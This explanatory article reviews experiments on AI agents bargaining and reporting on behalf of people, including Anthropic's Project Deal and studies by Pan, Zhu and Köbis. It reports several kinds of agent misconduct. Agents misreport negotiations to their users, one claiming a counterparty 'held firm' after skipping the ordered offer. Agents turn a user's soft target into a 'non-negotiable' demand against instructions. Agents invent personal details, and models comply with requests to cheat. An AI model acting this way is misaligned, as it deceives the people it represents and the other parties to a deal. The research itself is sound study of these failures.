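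## Claude agents trading employees' belongings: Anthropic's Project Deal

The car, chair and rental contract in those two studies were hypothetical, and the researchers decided how to score the agents. In December 2025, Anthropic had Claude agents trade its employees' belongings, at prices and in a manner the employees had chosen. It published the results of this experiment, Project Deal, in April 2026.

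### One interview, four markets

The 69 participants were volunteers from the company's San Francisco office. Each had a budget of $100, which the company paid out afterward as a gift card, plus whatever they had earned from sales and minus whatever they had spent. The experiment had five steps:

1. Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave.
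2. The researchers used the answers to write a system prompt, a standing set of instructions, for that person's agent.
3. The agents traded in four separate markets on Slack, the company's messaging program. A program gave them turns at random, and on its turn an agent could post an item, make an offer or close a deal.
4. Participants saw what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets and rated the results without knowing which market was real.
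5. The researchers revealed the real market, and people brought in their goods and exchanged them.

Nobody could intervene once trading began, and the agents didn't ask for approval before agreeing to a deal. Anthropic says it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

In two of the markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each agent had a 50% chance of running instead on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The real market was one of the all-Opus ones, so nobody lost money by having the weaker model. The losses described below come from deals that Anthropic never carried out.

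In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. They sold about a third of the listed items, at an average price of about $21.50.

### How repeated sales isolate the model's effect

The same people entered all four markets with the same belongings and the same instructions. If Haiku sold an item in one mixed market and Opus sold it in the other, the owner and the prompt were the same both times. Comparing such pairs of sales avoids the risk that one model's sellers happened to own better things. The buyer and the conversation could also differ, so a single pair proves little, but over many items these differences should roughly cancel out.

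Opus sold the 44 such items for $3.64 more on average than Haiku did. For a lab-grown ruby, Opus asked for $60 and several interested agents bid it up to $65, while Haiku asked for $40 and settled for $35. Opus sold a folding bike in need of repair for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

Expensive items like these can dominate an average in dollars. If the ruby and the bike were both among the 44 items, they account for $57 of the roughly $160 total difference, and the other 42 items differ by about $2.46 on average. A comparison in percentages would depend less on the expensive items.

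Anthropic's main estimate uses all 782 deals from the four markets and separates the two sides:

price = item's usual price + market effect + *a* × (Opus seller) + *b* × (Opus buyer)

Each term in brackets is 1 if that side's agent ran on Opus and 0 if it ran on Haiku. The all-Opus markets contain no Haiku agents to compare with, but they help establish each item's usual price. The estimates are $2.68 for *a* and −$2.45 for *b*, so an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer.

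Suppose that Ann's lamp sells for $20 when both agents run on Haiku. The formula then gives these prices:

| Ann's agent (seller) | Buyer's agent | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Haiku | $20.00 |
| Opus | Haiku | $22.68 |
| Haiku | Opus | $17.55 |
| Opus | Opus | $20.23 |

Ann gains from Opus mainly when the buyer doesn't have it. If both use it, the price hardly changes, so the better model's effect on price is mostly to move money from one person to the other.

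Anthropic reports p-values of 0.030 for the seller estimate and 0.015 for the buyer estimate. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the model made no difference. The estimates and p-values imply approximate 95% intervals, the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data, of about $0.26 to $5.10 for sellers and $0.48 to $4.42 for buyers. The evidence that Opus helped is fairly good, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

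The median price was $12, so a few dollars matter. The average person made just under three sales and just under three purchases per market, and at that rate the two effects add up to about $14.50 on a budget of $100. People with Opus also completed about two more deals (interval 0.8 to 3.3), compared with an average of fewer than six. Haiku agents may otherwise have made some of these deals, in which case the gain would shrink in a market where everyone had Opus.

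The estimates cover only completed deals, and Anthropic acknowledges that they may overstate the effect on price if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities. It also reports that Opus sellers averaged $24.18 when the buyer had Haiku and $18.63 when the buyer had Opus. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 from the like-for-like comparison because the raw averages cover different goods. Haiku may also have done especially badly against Opus sellers, which the formula doesn't allow for.

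Practical Ecommerce, a trade publication, doubts that better agents would earn online sellers much more. A skilled agent can't haggle when a shop's prices are fixed. It could still help a buyer by finding a better shop, but Project Deal didn't test that.

### Did people notice a worse agent?

After the trading, participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, both near the midpoint of 4. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage.

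An average on this kind of scale can hide unfair deals, because a 1 and a 7 average to 4, just as two fair deals do. If one end means the deal favored the seller and the other means it favored the buyer, an Opus agent's advantage would push ratings one way when it sold and the other way when it bought, and the two shifts would cancel. The average distance from 4 would measure unfairness better.

Participants also ranked their four sets of purchases and sales from best to worst. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.345), but it could also reflect a real preference for Opus. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to agree for the result to be significant on the usual test. If 65% of all such people preferred their Opus result, a sample of this size would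 give a significant result only about 31% of the time. Satisfaction with individual deals was 0.22 points higher with Opus on a 7-point scale, with an interval from roughly −0.3 to 0.7.

So the survey doesn't establish that people failed to notice. Those who preferred their Haiku result may also have had a good reason. Someone who got a book they had wanted for years might not care that another agent would have saved them $3.

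An ordinary user's situation is better evidence that a disadvantage can go unnoticed. These participants saw four outcomes side by side, which an ordinary user never does. Ann would learn that her lamp had sold for $17.55 but not that it could have sold for $22.68, and she wouldn't have watched the bargaining. If $17.55 was above her minimum, she would have no reason to complain.

### What a hard line achieved

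During the interviews, some participants asked Claude to be friendly to their colleagues. One, Mark, wanted people to think of him as nice and not as a haggler. Brian instead told Claude to negotiate hard and start with very low offers. Claude later read all the interviews and classified each person by whether they had asked for aggressive bargaining.

Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item sold, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher on average in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the difference in sale price fell to about $1 and was no longer significant. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less.

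The table sets these results beside the effects of the model, with approximate intervals worked out from the p-values.

| Outcome | Aggressive instructions | Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sells | +5.2 points (−8 to 18) | +6.6 points (−0.2 to 13.5) |
| Price for a seller | +$0.95 (−$0.76 to $2.66) | +$2.68 ($0.26 to $5.10) |
| Price for a buyer | +$0.56 (−$3.33 to $4.45) | −$2.45 (−$4.42 to −$0.48) |

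Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more than the instructions. Its estimates point that way, but the intervals for aggressive instructions are wide enough that such instructions could have saved a buyer $2.45, the same amount as Opus did.

The researchers assigned the models at random, so they could compare each person with themselves. But people chose their own bargaining style, so the aggressive sellers may have differed from the others in what they owned or how badly they wanted to sell it.

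The adjustment for asking prices raises another problem, because an agent can score lower on it while getting the seller more money. Anthropic says in a footnote that it measured how much of the range between a seller's minimum and asking price the agent captured. (It gives the result as 95 cents, but a share of a range isn't an amount of money, so that row of the table is the least certain.) Suppose Ann would accept $20 for her lamp. If she asks $40 and gets $30, her agent has captured half of the range. If she asks $60 and gets $35, it has captured only 37.5%, even though she has $5 more.

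Adjusting for asking price is right if aggressive people owned more valuable things. If they asked more for similar things, the high asking price was part of their aggressive bargaining, and the adjustment removes some of the effect being measured. Their asking prices were $26 higher but their sale prices were only $6 higher, which suggests that at least some of the difference came from asking more for similar things. But the more expensive items may have been harder to sell.

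### Why the instructions may have mattered so little

Anthropic doesn't think weak instruction-following is the reason, because Claude followed some odd instructions very well. A participant named Rowan asked his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so in post after post.

An agent can copy a person's voice more easily than their way of bargaining. It can sound like a cowboy in every line, but to bargain hard it has to refuse offers that it would otherwise accept. Rowan's agent told the whole market that it had up to $100 to spend on a bike, which helps sellers. It then agreed to pay $65 for the folding bike, halfway between the seller's $75 and its own $55. Rowan hadn't asked it to be tough, so it didn't disobey him, but the example is little evidence of whether Brian's agent was really tough. Researchers could check this in the transcripts by comparing how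 low aggressive buyers' first offers were and how quickly they gave in.

The market was also friendly. The agents traded on behalf of colleagues, the company had given everyone $100, and half the items sold for $12 or less. The gap between a seller's minimum and a buyer's maximum was so small that hard bargaining might gain only a dollar or two. Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive. Agents sometimes recognized each other. When one told a seller's agent that it was Claude, the seller's agent expressed delight at dealing with a fellow Claude.

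Another possibility is that the model has its own bargaining style, which a line in the prompt hardly changes. Opus and Haiku worked from the same interview with the ruby's owner, yet one opened at $60 and the other at $40, so the opening price must have come partly from the model. In Affonso's games, the company's small and frontier models also differed in how much they cooperated.

A test of shopping agents found similar differences in taste. Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog* gave three Claude models the same list of 20 coffees and asked each model 50 times to choose one. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 favored the dark roast with the most reviews, while Opus 5 chose a medium roast 48 times. The shopper had stated no preferences, so the test shows how the models choose without them but not whether they would override them.

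The small number of participants could explain the result, since 69 people are too few to detect a modest effect of their instructions. Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Swap* (2026), was a better test. Employees in six offices each gave away a book, and their Claude agents pitched and haggled to find them another one. The researchers then reran every trading floor dozens of times, changing the models and the agents' instructions. The model again affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. This makes it less likely that the first result was an accident of who took part, and it favors the idea that models have their own bargaining style, though it doesn't rule out an effect from the instructions.

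In the used-car experiment, by contrast, most of the variation in outcomes came from the people who wrote the instructions, and Anthropic acknowledges that the two results are in tension. One difference is that the car sellers wrote whole strategies and tested them in simulations, while Mark and Brian only mentioned a preference in a short chat, and Brian gave just one line of tactics.

Randomly assigning instructions, as Project Deal did with models, would separate these explanations. Each person's agent would be told to bargain hard in one market and to be kind in another, with the instruction for each market chosen at random and the same belongings for sale in both. If prices still didn't move but the aggressive agents made lower offers and conceded more slowly, the friendly market would be the likely cause. If their offers looked the same in both markets, the agents weren't following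 the instruction.

### A snowboard, a chair and 19 ping-pong balls

A few odd trades show how well the agents represented people when the instructions ran out.

One agent bought the employee it represented a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic found it a little uncanny that Claude had matched his taste so exactly. The agent copied his preferences but not the choice he would have made, because it did not know he already had the snowboard, and people who own one rarely want a second. This was also a single match among hundreds of deals, and people tend to remember and report striking coincidences.

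Project Swap measured the same thing more systematically. Participants ranked ten books, and each agent ranked them too after a five-minute chat with its person. On average, the two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of 45, compared with the 22 or 23 expected by chance. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. Some of the agreement may not come from knowledge of the individual, since a ranking by general popularity would probably beat chance too. The market fell short of its potential mainly because the agents lacked information about their people, and less because of how they traded.

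In Project Deal, two agents arranged for one employee to spend a day with another's dog. During the long discussion, the agent for an employee called Alé blamed a delay on a busy move to a new place and mentioned a chair that had become a talking point. Claude made up details like these. Anthropic suspects that it had slipped into playing a person chatting online instead of acting as someone's agent.

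The dog outing was free, so the agent's made-up story cost nobody any money. But the agent was making false statements on Alé's behalf, and it might have done the same during a sale. If it had invented another interested buyer, the other side could have paid more, and Alé would have been bluffing without having decided to. The agent made up the story without being told to be aggressive or trying to win.

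In the third case, an agent bought 19 ping-pong balls for $3, telling the seller they were a gift to itself. Its principal, Mikaela, had told it to buy one thing for itself for under $5, so the purchase isn't evidence that Claude wants things, but it does show how literally an agent may take such an instruction. Because this deal happened in the real market, the seller brought in the balls, and the company keeps them in the office on Claude's behalf.

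### Who took part, and who reported it

The participants were Anthropic employees who volunteered, and the company jokes that they may have had an abnormal willingness to let AI play a part in their lives. Other people may not share their enthusiasm, and may be less likely to say they would pay for such an agent, as 46% did. Of the 69 participants, 61 started the survey and 52 finished it, and those who dropped out may have been less impressed.

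Anthropic was also reporting on its own product, and the main finding, that a more capable model gets better deals, is a reason to pay for Opus instead of Haiku. The report does include less flattering results, such as the invented details and the possibility that people with weaker agents lose money without knowing it. Claude conducted the interviews, did the trading and classified the participants as aggressive or not, so a blind spot in the model could affect several stages.

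Every agent in both projects ran on Claude. Agents from the same developer may make opening offers, concede and split differences in compatible ways, which would make a market run smoothly but make it hard to tell how they would do against other developers' agents. The colleagues trading art supplies and plush toys also had little reason to try tricks such as prompt injection, which had already worked well for one entry in the MIT contest. Anthropic expects some participants to try such tricks in a market full of companies with their own incentives.

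## How agents bargain when the user takes part

Project Deal's agents closed deals without asking anybody. Most people who send an agent to buy or sell for them will probably want to check in, change their minds and approve the price. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), Pan, Lyu and colleagues tested how this kind of involvement changes an agent's bargaining. Agents whose users took part made bolder opening offers, conceded more slowly and earned more. They were also about six times as likely to present a user's flexible wish to the other side as a fixed demand (preference hardening).

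### Seven games with a simulated user

GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, simulated each user from a description of what the user wanted. Pan and colleagues ran every game in two versions. Without a user, both agents had their side's goals in their instructions and bargained alone. With a user, one agent still worked this way, but the other had to ask the user for its side's goals. That agent consulted the user before the first offer, could ask more questions along the way, and needed the user's consent to close a deal. The user didn't see the messages between the agents.

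The table shows how much more the side with the user earned than it did without one.

| Game | What the two sides settle | Change in payout |
|---|---|---|
| Buy-Sell | The price of an item that costs the seller 40 and is worth 90 to the buyer | +35.8% |
| Ultimatum | How to split $100, with counteroffers allowed | +25.9% |
| Service Contract | A freelance engineer's hourly rate and contract length | +19.2% |
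| Bike Sale | The price of a used bicycle | +12.4% |
| Car Sale | The price of a used car | +1.4% |
| CaSiNo | How two campers share food, water and firewood | +1.0% (not significant) |
| Deal or No Deal | How to share books, hats and balls | −0.7% (not significant) |

The agents ran on eight models: two from the GPT-5.6 family, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, three Qwen models, and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Both agents in a game used the same model. Each combination of game, model and version had 100 runs, for a total of 11,200.

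The average gain was 13.7%, but the payout rules differ between games. A car seller's payout is the whole price, so an extra $200 on $11,000 is a gain of less than 2%. A bicycle seller's payout is only the part of the price above $650, so selling for $710 instead of $700 is a gain of 20%.

Users made a clear difference only in the games where one side's gain is the other side's loss. They didn't help in the last two games, where both sides can benefit by trading items they value differently. The extra money therefore came mostly from the counterparty, apart from any deals that would otherwise have failed.

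### Bolder openings and smaller steps

| Measure | Without a user | With a user | Correlation with payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening offer | | 0.30 standard deviations more extreme | 0.39 |
| Average concession | | 0.37 standard deviations smaller | 0.18 |
| Offers made | 2.9 | 5.0 | |
| Runs with preference hardening | 2.92% | 17.35% | 0.08 |

Opening offers became less extreme in Deal or No Deal but did not change significantly in two other games. Concessions shrank in every game except CaSiNo.

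The concessions are smaller partly because the negotiations are longer. Pan and colleagues calculate the average concession by dividing the difference between an agent's first and last offers by the number of offers after the first. An agent that lowers its price from $750 to $700 therefore concedes about $26 per step if it makes 2.9 offers and $12.50 if it makes five.

Longer negotiations explain little of the rise in preference hardening. If every offer were equally likely to contain a hardened claim, going from 2.9 to 5.0 offers would raise the share of runs with at least one such claim from 2.92% to about 5%, well below the observed 17.35%. Some of the rise may come from users giving their agents more preferences to misstate. In Buy-Sell, for example, the agent without a user knew only that the item cost 40 and that more profit was better, while a user may add a target price.

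Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, labeled which runs contained hardening. Its labels agreed well with those of a researcher who checked 20 runs by hand (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), though that is a small sample.

Hardening had almost no correlation with better deals (0.08). It accounted for less than 1% of the variation in payouts, compared with about 15% for opening offers. Other kinds of hard bargaining can get better deals, as the MIT contest showed.

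### From "a strong target" to "non-negotiable"

In one run, the user described a preference as "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and warned the agent against making up a tougher limit. The agent then told the counterparty that the target was "non-negotiable".

Suppose Ann is selling a bicycle. She hopes for $720 but would take $650, and her agent tells the buyer that $720 is non-negotiable. A buyer who can pay $750 may well agree, but one who can pay only $700 and believes the agent will leave, and Ann will lose a sale that could have brought her up to $50 more than her minimum.

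Ann's agent failed to copy her preferences. A good twin of Ann would say yes if asked whether she would sell for $700, but her agent in effect said no. The agent in the real run also failed to copy the user's way of bargaining, since the user had asked it not to invent a limit.

It's also a false statement to the buyer, whether or not the agent acts on it. If the agent gives in and accepts $700, a price Ann would have agreed to, a test of final deals alone would show nothing wrong. But a buyer who could pay more might have paid $720 for a bicycle he could have had for $690, and Ann would have gained $30 from a bluff she never chose to make.

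Pan and colleagues don't count preference hardening as misbehavior, because it can be a legitimate tactic. Negotiators have long claimed to have no flexibility in order to make the other side concede. Their view seems right when the user wants the agent to bluff or wouldn't mind, but it doesn't excuse bluffing after the user has told the agent not to.

Agents have a good reason to hide a user's real limit. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models as negotiators for a user, and they revealed the user's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. The counterparty followed fixed rules and exploited any limit it learned, so a single revealing sentence could erase all the agent's gains. But an agent can keep a limit secret without lying, for example by truthfully saying "She's hoping for $720."

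### What agents told their own users

Agents also misled their users in 14.3% of runs, mostly by misreporting the negotiation. The rate ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents sent false or misleading messages to the counterparty in 5.5% of runs with a user, compared with 2.6% without one. Pan and colleagues count these messages separately from hardening. Neither misleading the user nor misleading the counterparty had any measurable relationship with payouts.

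Some of these agents bargained less hard than their users. In one split of $100, a user told the agent to make a firm closing offer of $42 and to accept the other side's $43 only if the other side refused. The agent skipped the offer, accepted $43 and told the user that the other side had "held firm". The user approved the deal without knowing that the agent had never offered $42.

### Advisor, coach or delegate

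A user can also decide how much of the bargaining to hand over. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Choose Your Agent* with 243 people in groups of three. The players traded colored chips that each of them valued differently, and nobody knew exactly what the chips were worth to the others. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. A game lasted nine turns, so each player made three proposals.

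Every group played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash:

- The advisor recommended a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore.
- The coach commented on a move that the player had drafted.
- The delegate made the move itself, and the player could read its reasons but not stop it.

Players chose on every turn whether to use the help, and the other players couldn't tell whether they had. The researchers measured gains as a share of the most the group could have earned. They compared the results with an earlier experiment, in which groups without AI reached 53.7%, or 17.9% per player.

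| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the group's gains, in points | +0.6 | +2.6 | +8.4 |
| Change in each player's gains, in points | +0.2 | +0.9 | +2.8 |
| Proposals made with the AI's help | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Players who would choose it again | 44% | 15% | 19% |

The remaining 21% wanted no AI at all.

Only the delegate seems to have helped, and the evidence that it did is weaker than the study's abstract suggests. The group result is significant by itself (p = 0.033), but not after a correction for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10). The gain per player doesn't add independent support, because it is the group's gain divided by three. The comparison groups also played at a different time.

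Players mostly preferred the advisor because it was useful and left them in charge. One wrote, "I also like that I still have full control." Those who chose the delegate liked having less to think about, and many of those who wanted no AI didn't trust it. The instructions deliberately did not mention that the model played better than people on average, so players had little reason to give up control.

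Zhu and colleagues attribute the results to what they call a human filter. People tend to propose small, even swaps, which feel fair and safe but waste turns. If Ann values a red chip at 30 cents and a blue one at 70, and Bob values them the other way round, swapping one chip earns each player 40 cents, while swapping six earns each $2.40. Players changed 29% of the advisor's proposals, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only 31% changed their own proposal after hearing from the coach.

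The filter can't be the whole explanation. Accepted trades that began with the advisor's help created almost as much value as the delegate's (3.20 against 3.29), and there were almost as many of them. Trades that players proposed without help differed more, creating 3.11 in the delegate games and 2.68 in the advisor games. The researchers suggest that the delegates' bolder offers improved everyone's trading, but they found no sign that players earned more when their opponents used AI more often. Time pressure may also have mattered. The model took about 10 seconds of a 60-second turn to answer, and players with an advisor still had to read the advice and decide in the time left.

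Being able to filter an advisor's suggestions is valuable to someone who wants an agent to copy their preferences faithfully. The delegate's prompt gave it the "sole directive" of earning its player as much as possible, regardless of the player's views on fairness. With an advisor, a person who prefers even swaps can keep making them.

Zhu and colleagues propose combining the two, with a delegate that acts by itself unless the user vetoes the move within a short time. Pan and colleagues' study with simulated users shows a risk in this, because many of the misreports happened when agents asked for approval. When the researchers removed the consent step for four of the models, the share of runs in which agents misled their users fell from 13.4% to 4.3%. Dropping approval would be a poor remedy, though, because approval can also catch false reports. One agent told its user that an offer included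 two hats and a ball, when it included only the hats. The software attached the exact terms to the request for consent, and the user refused. A veto should therefore be based on the exact terms, not the agent's summary.

### Where the hard line comes from

What the users said probably caused the firmer bargaining that raised payouts. When Pan and colleagues replaced the user with one who answered every question with "I'll leave it to you", the gain disappeared. A user who gave guidance only at the start raised payouts by 7.0%, about half the full effect. However, models also played the users in these games. With three of the agent models, payouts in the Ultimatum game rose by 24.9% when GPT-5.6 Terra played the user, but by only 10.8% when Claude Sonnet 5 did. Real users might ask for something gentler, as Mark did in Project Deal.

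Preference hardening seems to come from the agent. The prompt for the simulated users told them never to turn a soft target into a strict limit, and the user in the example above passed this on. Agents still misled passive users, who asked for nothing, in 8.6% of runs, so a user's presence can change an agent's conduct without any request. Pan and colleagues don't give hardening rates for passive users and leave the cause open.

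One possible cause is the model's idea of loyalty. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes a conflict between loyalty to the user and helpfulness to the person the agent is talking to, which ordinary assistants rarely face. A model that resolves it by treating the counterparty as an opponent may overstate the user's position as part of the job. *Loyal Agents* (2026) instead defines loyalty as control over information, which an agent can achieve by keeping quiet. Zhu and colleagues' delegates had a purely selfish goal, and players who made all their own proposals in those games earned at least as much as those who used the delegate. That game allowed no free conversation, though, so an agent had little chance to bluff. The agent that skipped the $42 offer also doesn't fit the explanation that agents are too loyal.

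The model may also carelessly drop the word "flexible" when it passes on the user's wish. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by running the same bicycle sale many times while varying whether the user asks for flexibility or permits bluffing, whether those words arrive in a live message or in the agent's written instructions, and whether the instructions add that loyalty includes being truthful about the user's limits.

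| Source of the hardening | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The user's wishes | It nearly disappears when the user asks for flexibility |
| The model's idea of loyalty | It continues with a flexible user but falls when the instructions redefine loyalty |
| The user's presence | It is more common with a live user than with the same words in writing |
| Carelessness | Agents also present real limits as flexible, about as often |

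The researchers should count hardened claims per message so that longer negotiations don't inflate the rate. Real people should write the users' side, because a model playing the user may reproduce the agent's assumptions about how a seller should behave.

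## Delegating a task that rewards lying

In Pan and colleagues' experiments, some agents misstated a user's position without being asked to, but sometimes the user wants the agent to lie. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave people the chance to earn a little more by having a machine report false numbers for them. People were much less honest when they delegated the reporting than when they did it themselves, especially when they didn't have to explicitly tell the machine to lie. When they did explicitly ask for a lie, language models complied far more often than human agents did.

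### Ten rolls of a die

In the die-roll task, participants see the result of a roll and report it, earning one cent for each point reported. Here, everyone saw the same ten rolls, totaling 35, on a computer screen. An honest participant earned 35 cents, and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. The stakes are tiny, but earlier research has linked behavior in this task to fare-dodging, school misconduct and deceptive sales.

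In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to report for themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways:

- Rules: for each of the six possible rolls, the participant stated which number the machine should report.
- Training examples: the participant chose one of three sets of past reports for the machine to learn from. One was honest, one was sometimes inflated, and one was all sixes.
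- A broad goal: the participant set a dial with seven notches, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

Suppose Ann rolls a 3 and wants the 6 cents. If she reports for herself, she has to enter a 6 while looking at the 3. If she writes rules, she has to write that a 3 becomes a 6. If she uses the dial, she turns it toward profit and never mentions a false number. Köbis and colleagues argue that people pass up dishonest money partly because they want to see themselves as honest, and that a vague instruction lets them take the money and keep that view of themselves.

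The machines in this study were simple programs, not language models. With the dial, for example, the program changed individual reports until they added up to a target between 35 and 60. The programs had no habits or values from training, so any difference in honesty came from what people asked for.

| How people reported | Honest | Honest if they had chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| For themselves | 95% | almost 0% |
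| Rules | about 75% | almost 0% |
| Training examples | about 50% | 33% |
| Goal dial | about 15% | 14% |

(The last column is simple arithmetic: one of three data sets is honest, and one of seven notches.)

A second study let 801 participants choose whether to delegate. About half did, regardless of the kind of instruction available, and those who delegated were about as honest as the participants in the first study.

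### How much of the drop is real

The 15% honesty rate for the dial is less shocking given how Köbis and colleagues scored it. They counted participants as honest only for choosing the last notch on the accuracy side, and treated all five middle notches as partial cheating. Someone who didn't care, or who thought the middle of the dial was a reasonable compromise, would count as a cheat. If participants had set the dial at random, 14% would have counted as honest.

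People using the dial weren't choosing at random. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, over 84% of them were dishonest, and between a third and a half of those cheated as much as they could. At least 28% of all dial users therefore chose the last notch, about twice the share expected from random choice. The main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of the three categories, and when they relabeled the dial so that it no longer mentioned accuracy.

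Honesty fell less with explicit rules, from 95% to about 75%, but this drop is harder to explain. A rule gives Ann no deniability because she has to write down the false number, and the researchers hadn't expected honesty to fall there. One possible reason is that Ann writes her rules once, while someone who reports personally and wants ten sixes has to lie eight separate times. Another is that filling in a table of settings feels more like playing a game than making a statement. The study's results don't show which explanation is right.

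In a supplementary study, participants didn't have to write anything and instead picked an agent based on its past reports. They still preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

### Who carries out the lie

Most people now instruct an agent in ordinary language, so in the third study 390 participants wrote one instruction for a human agent and one for a chatbot. The participants said about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, close to the share under explicit rules. Outside readers judged that 40% of the instructions did. The participants didn't ask the chatbot for significantly more cheating than the person.

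Another 975 people then acted as the human agents. The researchers paid them 5 cents for each report that matched what the author of the instruction wanted, so refusing to lie cost them money. OpenAI's GPT-4 received the same instructions. The institute reports how often each did as it was told:

| Request | Human agents | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | over 96% | over 96% |
| Cheat fully on the die rolls | 42% | 93% |
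| Declare no income in a tax game | 26% | 61% |

The researchers swapped the instructions to check that people hadn't simply phrased their requests to the machine more clearly. GPT-4 still cheated when it got requests meant for a person, and many people still refused requests meant for a machine.

Of the 390 instructions written for the machine, 55 (about 14 in every 100) asked for full cheating. At the rates above, GPT-4 would carry out roughly 13 of those 14, and human agents about 6.

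The tax game in the last row tests whether the result holds when the lie hurts somebody. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35% of what they declared went to the Red Cross. Someone who earned a dollar and declared nothing kept the whole dollar and cost the charity 35 cents. People and models both cheated on request less often in this game, but the gap between them remained. The researchers suggest that cheating may have fallen because everyone knows the norms about taxes.

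This time people did ask machines to cheat slightly more than human agents. They wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income on average and a human agent 85.0%. The tax data are messier than the die-roll data, though, because the researchers had to remove 257 of 993 participants whose instructions made no sense for the task, often because they had told the agent to work out the tax.

### Safeguards, and the age of the models

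Köbis and colleagues also gave the full-cheating requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.3. Without any safeguard, Llama cheated on the die rolls in 79% of cases and the other models, including GPT-4, in 98%.

The researchers then tried three reminders. One said in general terms that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity. Another said that misreporting a die roll is dishonest. The third forbade misreporting die rolls under any circumstances. They placed each reminder either in the system prompt, which the user doesn't see, or at the end of the user's own message.

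The flat prohibition at the end of the user's message worked best on all four models. It cut the odds of cheating on the die rolls by a factor of more than 100, and the odds of cheating on taxes by a factor of about 17. On the die rolls, GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating whichever reminder it got, but the three newer models still cheated in most cases unless the flat prohibition was at the end of the user's message. In the tax game, the milder reminders in the user's message also usually worked, except with Llama.

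This remedy is awkward because the prohibition has to name the particular lie, and a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add it. A company that offers only tax filing could add the prohibition to every message automatically, because it knows in advance which lies its customers might want. The operator of a general agent like the one in TechRadar's test would have to guess which lies to prohibit, because the agent handles tasks as different as booking garages and returning sweaters.

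All four models date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers ran the safeguard tests on the die-roll task in January 2025. There seems to be no published rerun on newer models. Developers have replaced these systems several times since, so 98% isn't an estimate of what a current agent would do, and it's hard to guess whether the figure would now be higher or lower. The oldest of the four was the easiest to correct, and Köbis and colleagues suspect this is because newer models had more training to please their users. But in Affonso's games, cooperation rose from version to version in one developer's models and fell in another's. Rerunning the test would take little work, since the instructions already exist.

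The researchers' other suggestions concern the people who give the instructions. Designers could always let people do the task themselves instead of delegating it, or make that the default. After trying both ways, 74% of participants in the third study and in the tax study said they would rather do such a task themselves next time. The researchers also suggest avoiding controls, like the dial, that make it easier for people to claim they don't know how the machine will interpret them.

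### When an agent made people fairer

Several earlier experiments found the opposite effect. *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented by autonomous agents* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) found that people bargained more fairly through programs they had set up beforehand than when they dealt with the other side directly. *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) found that people programmed self-driving cars to be more cooperative than they were when driving themselves. The researchers' explanation is that the short-term reward for selfishness is less noticeable when programming a car than when driving it. In the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making*, Gratch says they had expected AI representatives to make people more selfish, as research on human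 go-betweens suggested.

Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, tested a group task. Six players each start with 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, each player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account. If the account reaches 120 by the end, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses what they have left.

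In one version, each player chose one of five ready-made agents, which the researchers labeled only with letters. Three each gave a fixed amount (0, 2 or 4), one gave when the others had given little, and one gave when the others had given a lot. In another version, players built an agent by setting its first contribution and its responses to what the others gave. Players could not change their agents once the game began.

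| Who played | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| People | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Ready-made agents | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Agents that players built | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Three people and three agents | 11 of 16 (69%) |

This study alone is weak evidence that agents help, because the samples are small. Across the two agent-only versions, 20 of 23 groups succeeded, compared with 8 of 12 groups of people. A gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five even if agents made no difference.

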